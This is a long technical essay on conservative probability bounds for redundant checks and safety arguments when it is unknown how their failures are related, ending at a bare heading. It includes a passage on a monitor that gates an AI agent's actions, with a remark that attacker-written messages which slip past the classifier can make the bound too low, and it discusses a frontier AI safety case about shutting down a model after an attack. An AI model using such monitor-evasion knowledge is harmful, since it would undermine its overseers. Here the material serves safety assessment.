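Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that each of n checks fails. All the checks can fail together only on occasions when the most reliable one fails, so

P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

Adding up the marginal probabilities counts each occasion once for every check that fails on it. The sum is therefore at least the probability that one or more checks fail (a fact often called the union bound), which means that

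P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ)

If the sum is greater than 1, this lower bound is zero. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds, and neither derivation assumes anything about how the failures are related.

The marginals alone can't give tighter bounds, because each bound holds with equality for some joint distribution. We can represent all the occasions as a line of length 1, on which each check's failures cover a segment of length pᵢ. If every segment starts at the left end, all the checks fail together along the whole of the shortest segment. If the segments instead don't overlap, at least one check fails along their combined length. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, uses rearrangements of this kind to derive exact bounds for more complicated systems.

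The three checks that fail with probability 0.02 in good conditions and 0.6 in bad ones each have a marginal failure probability of 0.049. The probability that all three fail is therefore at most 0.049, and the probability that all three hold is at least 1 − 3 × 0.049 = 0.853. The true values are 0.0108 and 0.897.

### What the bounds cost

If safety requires all three checks to hold, the bound on the risk is 0.147 and the product rule gives 0.140, so dropping the independence assumption raises the estimate by only 5%. If one working check is enough, the bound is 0.049, which is more than 400 times the product rule's 0.00012 but only about 4.5 times the true risk.

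In a system where every assumption must hold, the risk is at least the largest violation probability and at most the sum of them all. With n assumptions, the sum therefore overstates the risk by at most a factor of n. When the sum is small, it is also very close to the product rule's estimate. For a thousand assumptions that are each false with probability one in a million, the sum is 0.001 and the product rule gives 0.0009995.

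In a system where one working check is enough, the bound is the failure probability of the best check, so adding checks that are no better does not lower it. For two shutdown channels that each fail once in a thousand demands, the bound is 0.001, and it stays there if the plant installs more channels of the same quality. To claim a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ from this bound, an assessor would need one channel that achieved 10⁻⁵ alone, which is beyond what random testing can support.

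A voting system can fail more often than its best check. Suppose a system fails if at least two of its three checks fail, and each check fails with probability 0.1. The checks produce 0.3 failures per occasion on average, and each system failure requires at least two, so the system fails with probability at most 0.15. It reaches this limit if the checks always fail in pairs and each pair fails together on 5% of occasions. The system then fails 1.5 times as often as a single check, whereas independent checks would give it a failure probability of 0.028.

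Salako proves the general result for systems that fail when at least k of n checks fail. With two-of-three voting, the limit is half the sum of the failure probabilities, unless one check fails more often than the other two combined. In that case, the limit is the sum of the two smaller probabilities. For example, if the checks fail with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2, the system fails with probability at most 0.03, because every system failure involves at least one of the two more reliable checks. Half the sum would be 0.115.

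### The sum of doubts

The bound for all-must-hold systems also applies to deductive arguments. *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) defines the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. In a deductively valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This is because a false conclusion requires at least one false premise, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most the same sum.

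Suppose a safety argument has three premises, which the assessor thinks are false with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005. If the conclusion follows from them, it is false with probability at most 0.035. The assessor does not have to consider whether the premises are related.

The lottery paradox, which Adams and Levine use as an example, shows that the conclusion can be as uncertain as the theorem allows. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the premise "this ticket will lose" has an uncertainty of 0.001 for each ticket. The 1,000 premises together imply that every ticket will lose. That conclusion is certainly false, so its uncertainty is 1, which equals the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

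When two arguments each establish the same conclusion, an assessor can apply the theorem to both and use the smaller sum. The plant described earlier has two shutdown channels, each relying on three assumptions that are false with probability 0.001. The doubts for each channel sum to 0.003, so the probability that both channels fail is at most 0.003, however the violations are related within or between channels. The estimate of this probability that treated all six assumptions as independent was 0.000009.

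The theorem applies only if the premises guarantee the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* contrasts such arguments with the inference from a thousand white swans to the conclusion that all swans are white. There, the premises can all be certain, so that their doubts add up to zero, while the conclusion is still in doubt. Many safety arguments have a similar gap. A developer might show that a system passed every test and conclude that it is safe. To use the theorem, the assessor has to add a premise such as "a system that passes these tests is safe" and include the doubt about it in the sum, and that doubt may be larger than all the others combined.

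Bloomfield and Rushby use a sum of doubts in Assurance 2.0, their framework for building and judging safety cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the framework as combining positive, negative and residual perspectives. The assessor first builds a sound argument for the claim and can then use subjective probabilities to measure confidence in it. In the framework's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), confidence in a claim depends on the doubts, missing assumptions and other potential "defeaters" against it. The safety case records how its authors dealt with each defeater, and the calculation of confidence includes the sum of the defeaters' significance.

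*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to safety cases for the most advanced AI models. The paper leaves open whether the resulting probability is worth the effort of producing it, but suggests that comparisons could help with deployment decisions even if the absolute figure is unreliable. It also gives a method for deciding which doubts to address first. The sum of the doubts offers some guidance, because halving a doubt of 0.02 lowers the bound by more than eliminating one of 0.005.

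Adding up doubts gives no useful bound when an argument has many moderately doubtful premises. If four assumptions each hold with probability 0.75, their uncertainties add up to 1, so the guaranteed probability that all four hold is zero. The product rule would give 0.32. The true probability can be zero, because exactly one assumption might be false on every occasion, just as exactly one ticket wins a four-ticket lottery. Bhardwaj and colleagues state more generally that the lower bound for m components is zero whenever their mean reliability is at most 1 − 1/m. With 20 components, the mean must exceed 95% before the bound guarantees anything.

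*Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) draws a similar conclusion about everyday reasoning. If a person accepts every statement whose probability is at least 1 − ε, then anything that follows from k of these statements has a probability of at least 1 − kε. Deriving a contradiction takes about 1/ε of them. For example, if each statement is 99% likely, anything that follows from ten of them is at least 90% likely, but a hundred of them may be inconsistent.

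The assessor can avoid a floor of zero by justifying a claim about the direction of the dependence. If the four assumptions are associated in Esary and colleagues' sense, the product of their probabilities is a valid floor, so the probability that all four hold is at least 0.32. Association does not improve the upper bound on the probability that every redundant check fails, because associated checks can still always fail together.

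### Bounds at each value of the composite

An assessor who knows how each check performs in different conditions can apply the same bounds to each condition separately. At a given value z of the composite quantity, all the checks fail with probability at most the smallest pᵢ(z). Averaging over the values of Z gives

P(all fail) ≤ E[min pᵢ(Z)]

This uses the same test results as the averaging formula for conditionally independent checks but does not assume conditional independence.

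The bound is never larger than the smallest marginal failure probability, and it is smaller whenever different checks do best in different conditions. In the software example with two classes of input and two methods of opposite strengths, each method has a marginal failure probability of 0.11, so the marginals alone allow a joint failure probability of up to 0.11. But in each class, one of the methods fails 2% of the time, so the joint failure probability is at most 0.02. If the failures are also independent within each class, the joint failure probability is 0.004.

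If the same check is the most reliable in every condition, this calculation does not improve the bound on joint failure. In the running example, each of the three checks fails with probability 0.02 in good conditions and 0.6 in bad ones, so the bound is still 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.049.

The floor on the probability that all three hold does improve, from 0.853 to 0.893. In good conditions, at least one check fails with probability at most 0.06. In bad conditions, the three failure probabilities add up to 1.8, but the probability that at least one check fails cannot exceed 1. The overall risk is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.107, which gives the new floor. The product rule's figure of 0.860 is below this floor, so the assessor can reject it as too pessimistic without knowing how the checks fail together.

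Coarse bands do less harm to this bound than to the averaging formula. The formula gave too low a joint failure probability when "bad conditions" combined moderate and extreme ones, but the bound remains valid in that case. Within a band, the smallest of the checks' average failure probabilities is at least as large as the average of the smallest failure probability under each condition, so merging conditions can only loosen the bound. Omitting an important influence from Z therefore makes the bound less precise but not optimistic, provided that each check's average failure probability within each band is right. That average depends on how often each hidden condition occurs, so it can change when the system moves to a new site.

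### Searching every combination

The assessor may have other information, such as how often certain pairs of checks fail together. Boole posed the general problem of finding the limits on one probability given several others. Salako credits Theodore Hailperin's 1965 work with solving it for any combination of events using linear programming. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a sum, subject to conditions that are also sums.

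For three checks, the unknowns are the probabilities of the eight combinations of failing and holding. Write x₁₁₀ for the probability that the first two checks fail and the third holds, and so on. To find the highest possible probability that all three running-example checks fail, a computer maximises x₁₁₁ subject to these conditions:

- none of the eight unknowns is negative, and they add up to 1
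- x₁₀₀ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₁ = 0.049, since these are the combinations in which the first check fails
- the corresponding sums for the second and third checks also equal 0.049

The answer is 0.049, as before. Minimising x₀₀₀ instead gives 0.853. Measuring how often two checks fail together adds another condition. In this example, each pair fails together with probability 0.95 × 0.02² + 0.05 × 0.6² ≈ 0.0184, so x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = 0.0184, and similarly for the other pairs.

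Once the assessor knows all three marginals and all three pairs, only one unknown is left, the probability t that all three checks fail. By inclusion–exclusion, which corrects a sum for occasions counted more than once,

P(all hold) = 1 − (sum of the marginals) + (sum of the pairs) − t

Here this is 0.908 − t. All three checks cannot fail together more often than two of them do, so t is between 0 and 0.0184, and P(all hold) is between 0.890 and 0.908. The results so far are:

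| Information used | All three fail | All three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals only | at most 0.049 | at least 0.853 |
| Marginals within good and bad conditions | at most 0.049 | at least 0.893 |
| Marginals and pairs | at most 0.018 | at least 0.890 |
| True value | 0.0108 | 0.897 |

Measuring how often pairs of channels fail together is more useful for rare failures in a redundant system. Suppose three channels each fail on one demand in a thousand, and any two fail together on one in ten thousand. Knowing the pairwise rates lowers the upper bound on the probability that all three fail from 0.001 to 0.0001. The lower bound is zero, so we can't tell from these rates whether the third channel is worth having.

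The main practical difficulty is that the number of unknowns in the linear program doubles with each check, so thirty checks have more than a billion. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a monitor that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The paper replaces the full linear program with a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the relationships between pairs of facts. The result is never lower than the true worst-case risk but may be higher, so the monitor may block some safe actions.

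One of their examples shows why the monitor should combine probabilities before deciding. An agent is about to send an outside service a request that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message contains protected information and 0.25 that the second does. A monitor that judges each message separately and blocks only when a probability exceeds 0.5 would allow the request. But the probability that at least one message contains protected information could be as high as 0.70. It would be 0.59 if the two were independent, and 0.45 if the second message contained it only when the first did. The bound therefore justifies blocking the request, although blocking might turn out to be unnecessary.

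These bounds hold under any dependence, but they can fail if the marginal probabilities are wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change how often the agent's tools fail. If an attacker can write messages that the classifier usually misses, the classifier's measured error rate is too low, and the bound may be too low as well.

### Adding back too many pairs

Assessors often try to improve the floor of 1 minus the sum of the marginals by adding back the probabilities of joint failure, which the sum counts more than once. They can easily add back too much. For example, suppose three assumptions are false with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and each pair is false together with probability 0.02. The marginals alone give a floor of 0.77, and adding back all three pairs gives 0.77 + 0.06 = 0.83.

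By inclusion–exclusion, P(all hold) = 0.83 − t, where t is the probability that all three assumptions are false together. Since t can range from 0 to 0.02, 0.83 is a ceiling and the valid floor is 0.81. The marginals and two of the pairwise probabilities give the same floor.

This generalises to any number of checks. Draw each check as a point, and join the points with lines so that there is exactly one route between any two. For n checks, this takes n − 1 lines. Then

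P(all hold) ≥ 1 − (sum of the marginals) + (sum of the joint failure probabilities of the joined pairs)

The Hunter–Worsley bound is an upper limit on the probability that at least one check fails. It adds up the checks' individual failure probabilities, then subtracts the joint failure probabilities of selected pairs. The pairs must form no loop when each is drawn as a line between two checks. If m checks fail on the same occasion, the sum counts that occasion m times. At most m − 1 lines can connect m points without forming a loop, so the subtraction removes at most m − 1 of those counts, and the occasion is still counted at least once. The bound is tightest when the selected pairs have the largest possible total joint failure probability.

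Adding back every pair overcorrects when three or more checks fail at once. When three fail, summing the marginals counts the occasion three times, and adding back the pairs removes all three counts, as if nothing had failed. The error grows quickly with the number of checks. Suppose ten checks each fail with probability 0.01 and always fail together. Adding back all 45 pairs gives 1 − 0.10 + 0.45 = 1.35, which is impossible for a probability. Adding back only nine pairs that link all ten checks gives 0.99, the correct probability that no check fails.

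The figures of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 come from Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They propose passing an AI agent's plans through three layers of checks, which cover the user's intent and applicable rules, the state of the environment, and physical movement. Their example is a service robot in a care home, and the system is safe only if all three layers work. They correctly present 0.770 as a lower bound, but they also present 0.830, which adds back all three pairs, as a valid lower bound.

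Their own example contradicts this label. When they assume that all three layers fail together with probability 0.004, the full inclusion–exclusion formula gives 0.826, below the supposed floor of 0.830. The discrepancy grows when they raise the joint failure probability of each pair to 0.03, for which their formula gives 0.860. With these marginals, all three layers must fail together at least 1% of the time, because the most reliable layer fails only 5% of the time and fails together with each of the other two 3% of the time. The probability that all three hold is therefore at most 0.85.

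Bensalem and colleagues also calculate the probability of safety with the chain rule and get 0.857. Inclusion–exclusion and the chain rule are both exact, so their results should agree. For the chain rule, they assume that the second layer works 94% of the time when the first has worked, which would make these two layers fail together with probability 0.043 rather than 0.02. Bensalem and colleagues use all these figures as illustrations and do not claim to certify a real robot. But a linear program would have detected the conflict, because no joint distribution satisfies all of their assumptions.

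They also warn that a higher rate of joint failure makes their bound look better while the true risk increases. But with fixed marginals, the risk in an all-must-hold system tends to fall as joint failures become more common. For example, raising the joint failure probability of each pair from 0.02 to 0.03 moves the possible range for the probability that all three hold from 0.81–0.83 to 0.83–0.85.

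### A certified floor for four agents

Real measurements have sampling error, so a linear program that treats them as exact may give a floor that is too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore replace each measured frequency with a confidence interval, and the program searches every joint distribution whose probabilities lie within all the intervals. To have 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, they divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them. This is another use of the union bound, and it works even though the errors in the intervals are related.

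They tried the method on four AI agents that ran the same model on the same 717 missions, in a smaller experiment separate from the 18,000-mission one. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. The linear program did not use this figure, only the success rates of smaller groups:

| | Single agents and pairs | Single agents, pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of measured frequencies | 10 | 14 |
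| Range if the frequencies were exact | 0.508–0.557 | 0.527–0.534 |
| Floor with 95% confidence | 0.2455 | 0.4116 |

Adding the four triples narrowed the range by 86% and raised the certified floor by about 17 percentage points. The floor is still well below the observed rate. Most of the gap comes from sampling error, since the lower end of the range would be 0.527 if the measured frequencies were exact.

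Measuring more combinations can also lower the floor, because each additional interval takes a share of the 5% and makes the others wider. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this by dividing the 5% among all fourteen intervals from the start, even when they use only ten. This lowers the floor from single agents and pairs from 0.2455 to 0.2357, but adding the triples can no longer reduce it.

The linear program was unnecessary for these four agents. They had all worked on the same missions, so one could count how often all four succeeded, and an ordinary confidence interval for that rate has a lower limit of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend this direct count whenever the whole system has run from end to end. The linear program is for cases in which testers have run smaller groups of components together but not the full set. In either case, the lower limit applies only to the mix of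 missions, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced the data.

### Why a fitted model is not a bound

An assessor could choose a plausible family of joint distributions and fit it to the data, instead of considering every possible joint distribution. A common choice is a Gaussian copula. A copula is a rule for combining marginal distributions into a joint one. In a Gaussian copula, each check has a hidden score, and the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution. A check holds if its score is above a threshold, which the assessor sets to match the check's measured success rate. The correlations between the scores determine how often the checks fail together.

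In the simplest version, each score is a weighted sum of a factor common to all the checks and a part specific to that check. A model of this kind therefore assumes that the checks are independent given the common factor, a composite quantity that nobody observes.

Such a model can fit all the marginals and pairs perfectly and still be wrong about three checks together. Of Bhardwaj and colleagues' two distributions with the same marginals and pairs, one is a Gaussian copula, with a correlation of 0.64 between the hidden scores, and all three checks hold with probability 0.392. The other puts this probability at 0.330, the lowest value that a linear program allows. In that distribution, no occasion has exactly one working check:

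| Checks that hold | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.330 |
| Exactly two | 0.404 |
| Exactly one | 0 |
| None | 0.265 |

If this is the true distribution, the copula is optimistic for both kinds of system. It overstates the probability that all three checks hold and understates the probability that all three fail (0.204 instead of 0.265). For three checks with fixed marginal and pairwise probabilities, these two probabilities have a fixed sum, so overstating one means understating the other by the same amount.

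Bhardwaj and colleagues tested what happens when an assessor fits the copula and reports a lower limit with 95% confidence. They generated 200 artificial data sets of each size from each distribution. To calculate the limit, they used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and refits the model to see how much the answer varies. A limit is correct if it is no higher than the true probability that all three checks hold:

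| Missions in each data set | Correct limits, copula true | Correct limits, copula false |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The method worked as it should when the copula was the true distribution, but more data made the results worse when the copula was false. In that case, as the data accumulate, the fitted value approaches 0.392 and the bootstrap's estimate of its uncertainty shrinks, so the lower limit eventually rises above the true value of 0.330 and stays there. The floor from the linear program was correct for all 1,600 data sets.

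For the false case, Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme distribution, the one that makes the copula most optimistic about all three checks holding. The experiment does not show how often fitted copulas fail on real systems.

Counting how often all three checks hold would reveal the error in this example, because a few hundred missions are enough to distinguish 0.392 from 0.330 fairly reliably. For rare failures, counting may be impractical. If three channels each fail once in a thousand demands and each pair fails together once in ten thousand, the probability that all three fail could be anything from 0 to 0.0001. A fitted copula would give one value in that range, and checking it could take hundreds of thousands of demands. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report the copula's figure only as a diagnostic. If it is far above the linear program's lower bound, unmeasured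 combinations could greatly affect the risk.

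## Judging a safety argument when the dependence itself is uncertain

For two redundant checks, the Boole–Fréchet bound is often far above the true risk, and the product rule may be far below it. Many assessors, having looked at how two teams built two channels, are fairly sure, but not certain, that the channels fail together no more often than the product rule predicts. An assessor who can put a number on this confidence can calculate a bound from it.

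### Ninety-five per cent sure

Suppose two checks each fail with probability 0.01, and one working check is enough for safety. The assessor is 95% confident that the joint failure probability is no higher than the product, 0.0001. If that is wrong, the checks might always fail together, with probability 0.01. Taking the worst value in each case gives

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595

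This bound is about six times the product, and 84% of it comes from the 5% doubt. Proving that the checks never fail together in the favourable case would lower the bound only to 0.0005, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 0.00035.

The calculation has a hidden premise, which is that each check fails with probability 0.01 whether or not the assessor is right about the dependence. Often the same discovery would undermine both beliefs. If the two teams turn out to have copied each other's work, for example, they may have been careless in other ways too. Suppose 0.01 is really an average, and each check fails with probability 0.1 if the assessor is wrong and about 0.0053 if the assessor is right. The bound is then

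0.95 × 0.0053² + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

which is more than eight times the earlier figure. In the extreme case, the checks fail only if the assessor is wrong, each with probability 0.2. The bound is then 0.01, so the 95% confidence has gained nothing over the Boole–Fréchet bound.

### "Not worse than independence"

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed this kind of bound after talking to engineers involved in licensing a protection system with two software channels. The system needed a pfd of no more than 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, and multiplied the two figures. They accepted that the channels might be somewhat dependent, but thought the figures were pessimistic enough to make up for it. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this offsets optimism about independence with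 pessimism about the channel pfds without measuring either.

Littlewood and Povyakalo describe the dependence between two channels by the ratio of their joint probability of failure on demand (pfd) to the product of their individual pfds. A ratio of 1 means independence. Some safety engineers had told them they were, say, 90% confident that two channels would fail independently. For the engineers' figures, the ratio could be anything from 0 to 100, and Littlewood and Povyakalo think it unreasonable to put 90% confidence on one exact point of a continuous scale. They ask instead for the assessor's confidence that the ratio is at most 1, which they call "not worse than independence".

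The assessor therefore supplies the two pfds and a doubt d, which is the probability that the ratio is above 1. If pA is the smaller pfd, then

P(both fail) ≤ (1 − d) × pA × pB + d × pA

The product of the engineers' figures already equals the target of 10⁻⁶, so any doubt puts the bound above the target. A doubt of 5% gives a bound of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. If the engineers believe their figures are pessimistic, they have to say by how much, so Littlewood and Povyakalo rework the example with pairs of pfds whose product is 10⁻⁷.

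Testing the whole system can reduce the bound. Suppose the system handles N demands without a failure. A long run of successes would be unlikely if the joint pfd were as high as pA, so it is strong evidence against that value. It is only weak evidence against a joint pfd just above the product, but a value that low would do little harm. The most damaging value, z, lies between these extremes. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that a worst case among the beliefs consistent with the assessor's statements puts probability 1 − d on the product and d on z.

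In one of their examples, both channels have a pfd of 0.001 and the doubt is 10%. The bound is about 0.0001 before testing. After 2,000 demands without a failure, the bound falls to 0.00002, z is 0.00054, and the doubt falls to 3.7%.

A claim of 10⁻⁶ is much harder to support. These are the numbers of failure-free demands it would take:

| Channel pfds | Doubt of 10% | Doubt of 1% |
|---|---|---|
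| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | 43,667 | 1,055 |
| 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 10,642 | none |

The product is the same in both rows, but the second pair needs fewer tests because one of its channels is already within a factor of ten of the target. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that relying on such a channel defeats the purpose of redundancy, which is to build a very reliable system from channels of modest reliability.

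An assessor can also run the calculation backwards to find how much doubt is acceptable for a given claim. If each channel has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and the system has handled 100,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can claim 10⁻⁶ with a doubt of up to 23%. Running that many tests is demanding but perhaps feasible, since the assessors of a proposed UK reactor expected to have 50,000. Supporting the same claim without any knowledge of the channels would take more than a million tests.

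It is harder to say whether a doubt below 23% is reasonable. The only data Littlewood and Povyakalo could find came from Knight and Leveson's student programs. Statistical tests did not reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. But failing to reject a hypothesis is weak evidence for it. The 162 pairs may be those with one version from each university, since there are exactly that many. If so, 72 of them include a version that never failed, and no test could have rejected the hypothesis for those. The tests rejected it for 23 of the other 90, or about 26%. Littlewood and Povyakalo also caution that the student programs were not comparable to a real protection system.

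They consider the method most useful for challenging claims. A regulator can work out the largest doubt that a claim tolerates and ask the developer to defend a smaller one. They warn that the bound is conservative only for the average pfd. The worst-case belief assigns zero probability to any pfd above z, so it should not be used to judge how likely a much higher pfd is.

### A channel that almost never fails

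Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a simple channel, C + PA × PB, relies on the probability that the channel is perfect. Testing is weak evidence of perfection, because a program with no faults and one with a tiny probability of failure on demand would both pass. Zhao and others found that in the worst case, even an infinite run of successes would not increase confidence in perfection.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore settle for a channel that is "quasi-perfect", meaning that its pfd is at most some small number ε. If a reactor makes about two demands a year for 50 years, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. Let pA be the pfd of the complex channel A, and let qB be the probability that the simple channel B is not quasi-perfect. Then

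P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − qB) + pA × qB

The second term is Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The first allows for the small chance that B fails even though it is quasi-perfect.

The assessor does not know pA or qB and may be unable to say how beliefs about them are related. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁷, and the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that qB is below 0.01. The bound on the average system pfd depends on what else the assessor is willing to say:

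| Additional belief | Bound on the average pfd |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| The averages of pA and qB are no higher than those limits | 0.0003 |
| pA is certainly below 0.001 and qB is certainly below 0.1 | 0.000005 |

The first bound is high because the two 5% doubts might coincide, and the assessor's stated beliefs would then allow for both channels failing on every demand. The two certain limits lower the bound by a factor of nearly 10,000, so most of the reassurance comes from them. If the certain limit on pA were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the last bound would be almost ten times higher.

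The two 95% beliefs alone allow the assessor to be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, because the two 5% doubts add up to 10%. The average pfd could still be 0.05, since this confidence statement doesn't limit how high the pfd is in the other 10% of cases. A regulator who sees only the confidence statement could easily overlook this.

### The worst prior that fits the stated beliefs

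These calculations are examples of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is a complete probability distribution for an unknown quantity such as a pfd, and updates it on the evidence. Few assessors can honestly state a complete prior. With the conservative method, an assessor states only a few beliefs, then takes the worst result that any prior consistent with them gives after updating on the evidence.

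*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) applies worst-case reasoning to a single channel. Suppose an assessor says only that they are 90% confident that the channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts 90% of the probability at 0.001 and 10% at 1, so the average pfd is about 0.1. A single success rules out a pfd of 1, and after 1,000 demands without a failure, the highest average pfd that any consistent prior can give is about 0.00104.

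Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general solution for software that has handled some demands and failed on others. If the assessor has stated only a single limit, as in the last example, one failure reduces the guaranteed probability of surviving future demands to zero, however many demands the software has handled. This is because the worst prior puts the favourable 90% of the probability at a pfd of exactly 0, which the failure rules out, and the other 10% very close to 1. To avoid this, the assessor must give evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

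Salako and Muhammad also compare the method with a uniform prior, which treats all pfds between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and use the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the same confidence requires 46,861 successes. The roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's shape within each range, which few assessors could defend.

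The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest probability of surviving the next 46 demands may not give the lowest probability that the pfd is below some limit. An assessor who wants conservative answers to both questions has to do a separate calculation for each.

All these results assume that the tests are independent of each other for a given pfd. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this assumption can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high pfd may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. For example, a channel with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has about a 5% chance of passing the earlier test of 30,000 demands if they are independent. If the demands instead come in runs of 100 so similar that the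 channel handles all of them or none, there are effectively only 300 tests, and the chance rises to 97%, so passing is hardly any evidence of a lower pfd.

Salako and Zhao let the assessor state a doubt that the tests are independent and include that doubt in the search for the worst case. They illustrate this with a nuclear protection system. Salako and Muhammad, summarising this work, report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

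### A second line of argument

Assessors who doubt one argument often ask for another that supports the same claim in a different way, such as a mathematical proof alongside a testing record. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, consider how diversity affects confidence in such arguments. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare the informal case for them to the case for writing several versions of a program. If the comparison holds, the arguments should share those programs' weakness of failing together.

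Suppose each of two lines of argument has a 4% chance of containing a flaw of its own, and both rely on a specification that has a 1% chance of being wrong. Each line then has about a 5% chance of being unsound. The chance that both are unsound is about 1.2%, mostly because of the shared specification, whereas multiplying the two 5% figures as if the lines were independent would give 0.25%. As in the beta-factor model, adding more lines that rely on the same specification could not bring the chance below 1%.

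A second line of evidence can lower confidence in the claim it supports. In a simple example, an assessor wants to show that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no more than 0.001. The pfd is either 0.0005, with probability 0.9, or 0.01, with probability 0.1. Monitoring software decides whether each response was correct, but there is a 5% chance that this software is broken and reports every response as correct.

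The first line of argument, 500 laboratory tests with no reported failures, reduces the doubt about the claim from 10% to 0.8%. The second is a record of 4,500 demands in operation, again with no reported failures. If the same monitoring software produced both records, adding the second raises the doubt to 4.2%. Even a good system would probably have failed at least once in 5,000 demands, so the perfect record suggests that the monitor is broken, and a broken monitor's reports are no evidence about the system. If a separate monitor, with its own 5% chance of being broken, had produced the second record, the doubt would have fallen to 0.3%.

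With newer methods for scoring safety arguments, the assessor must say whether two pieces of evidence are independent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Combining two such opinions raises the belief to 0.89 if the assessor treats them as independent, but leaves it at 0.8 if the assessor treats them as dependent and averages them.

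The choice between these rules depends on what "independent" means. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the information behind them does not overlap, and they note that this differs from statistical independence. The laboratory tests and the operating record in the example do not overlap, so an assessor who applied this definition literally could combine them as independent, even though both relied on the same faulty monitor.

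### Seven claims at 99.3%

AI companies now face the question of how to combine doubts. *Confidence* (2007), by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, argues that a proper assessment of risk requires a number for the confidence in a safety claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to calculate such a number for part of an argument about cyberattacks. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut down the model. The claim rests on seven components, counting the evidence for each step and the side-claims that support the reasoning.

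With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9 for the seven components, the product rule gives the claim a probability of about 0.17, and summing the doubts gives a lower bound of zero. To reach 95% confidence in the claim by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. The paper describes this as extremely difficult, and these seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

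The sum of doubts does not assume independent claims, although the paper says that both methods do. It gives almost the same requirement as the product rule, so the independence assumption does not explain why the requirement is so strict. Positive dependence could only relax it. The paper notes that the same team and budget might support the detection, updating and shutdown steps, so their failures might coincide. If the doubts about all seven components coincided completely, 95% confidence in each would be enough. With the illustrative figures, the probability of the claim could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and 0.17 is only one value in that range.

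The paper also raises the objection that, under both methods, every additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough argument tends to score worse than a careless one. Suppose one developer lists three premises, and another lists the same three plus two more that the first took for granted. If each premise is 99% certain, the product rule gives the first argument 97% and the second 95%. But the second argument is no weaker. The first score is too high because the developer treated two uncertain premises as certain.

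The objection is more serious when an author counts one doubt several times. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the testers failed to bring out what a model can do, and a careful author includes this doubt in four separate claims about the model's abilities. The product rule then gives a total doubt of about 19%, although the real doubt is 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the resulting confidence by hand in such cases, which the paper criticises as subjective. A better remedy is to state the shared weakness once, as its own premise, and to estimate the other claims assuming that premise holds.

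### Asking for one probability at a time

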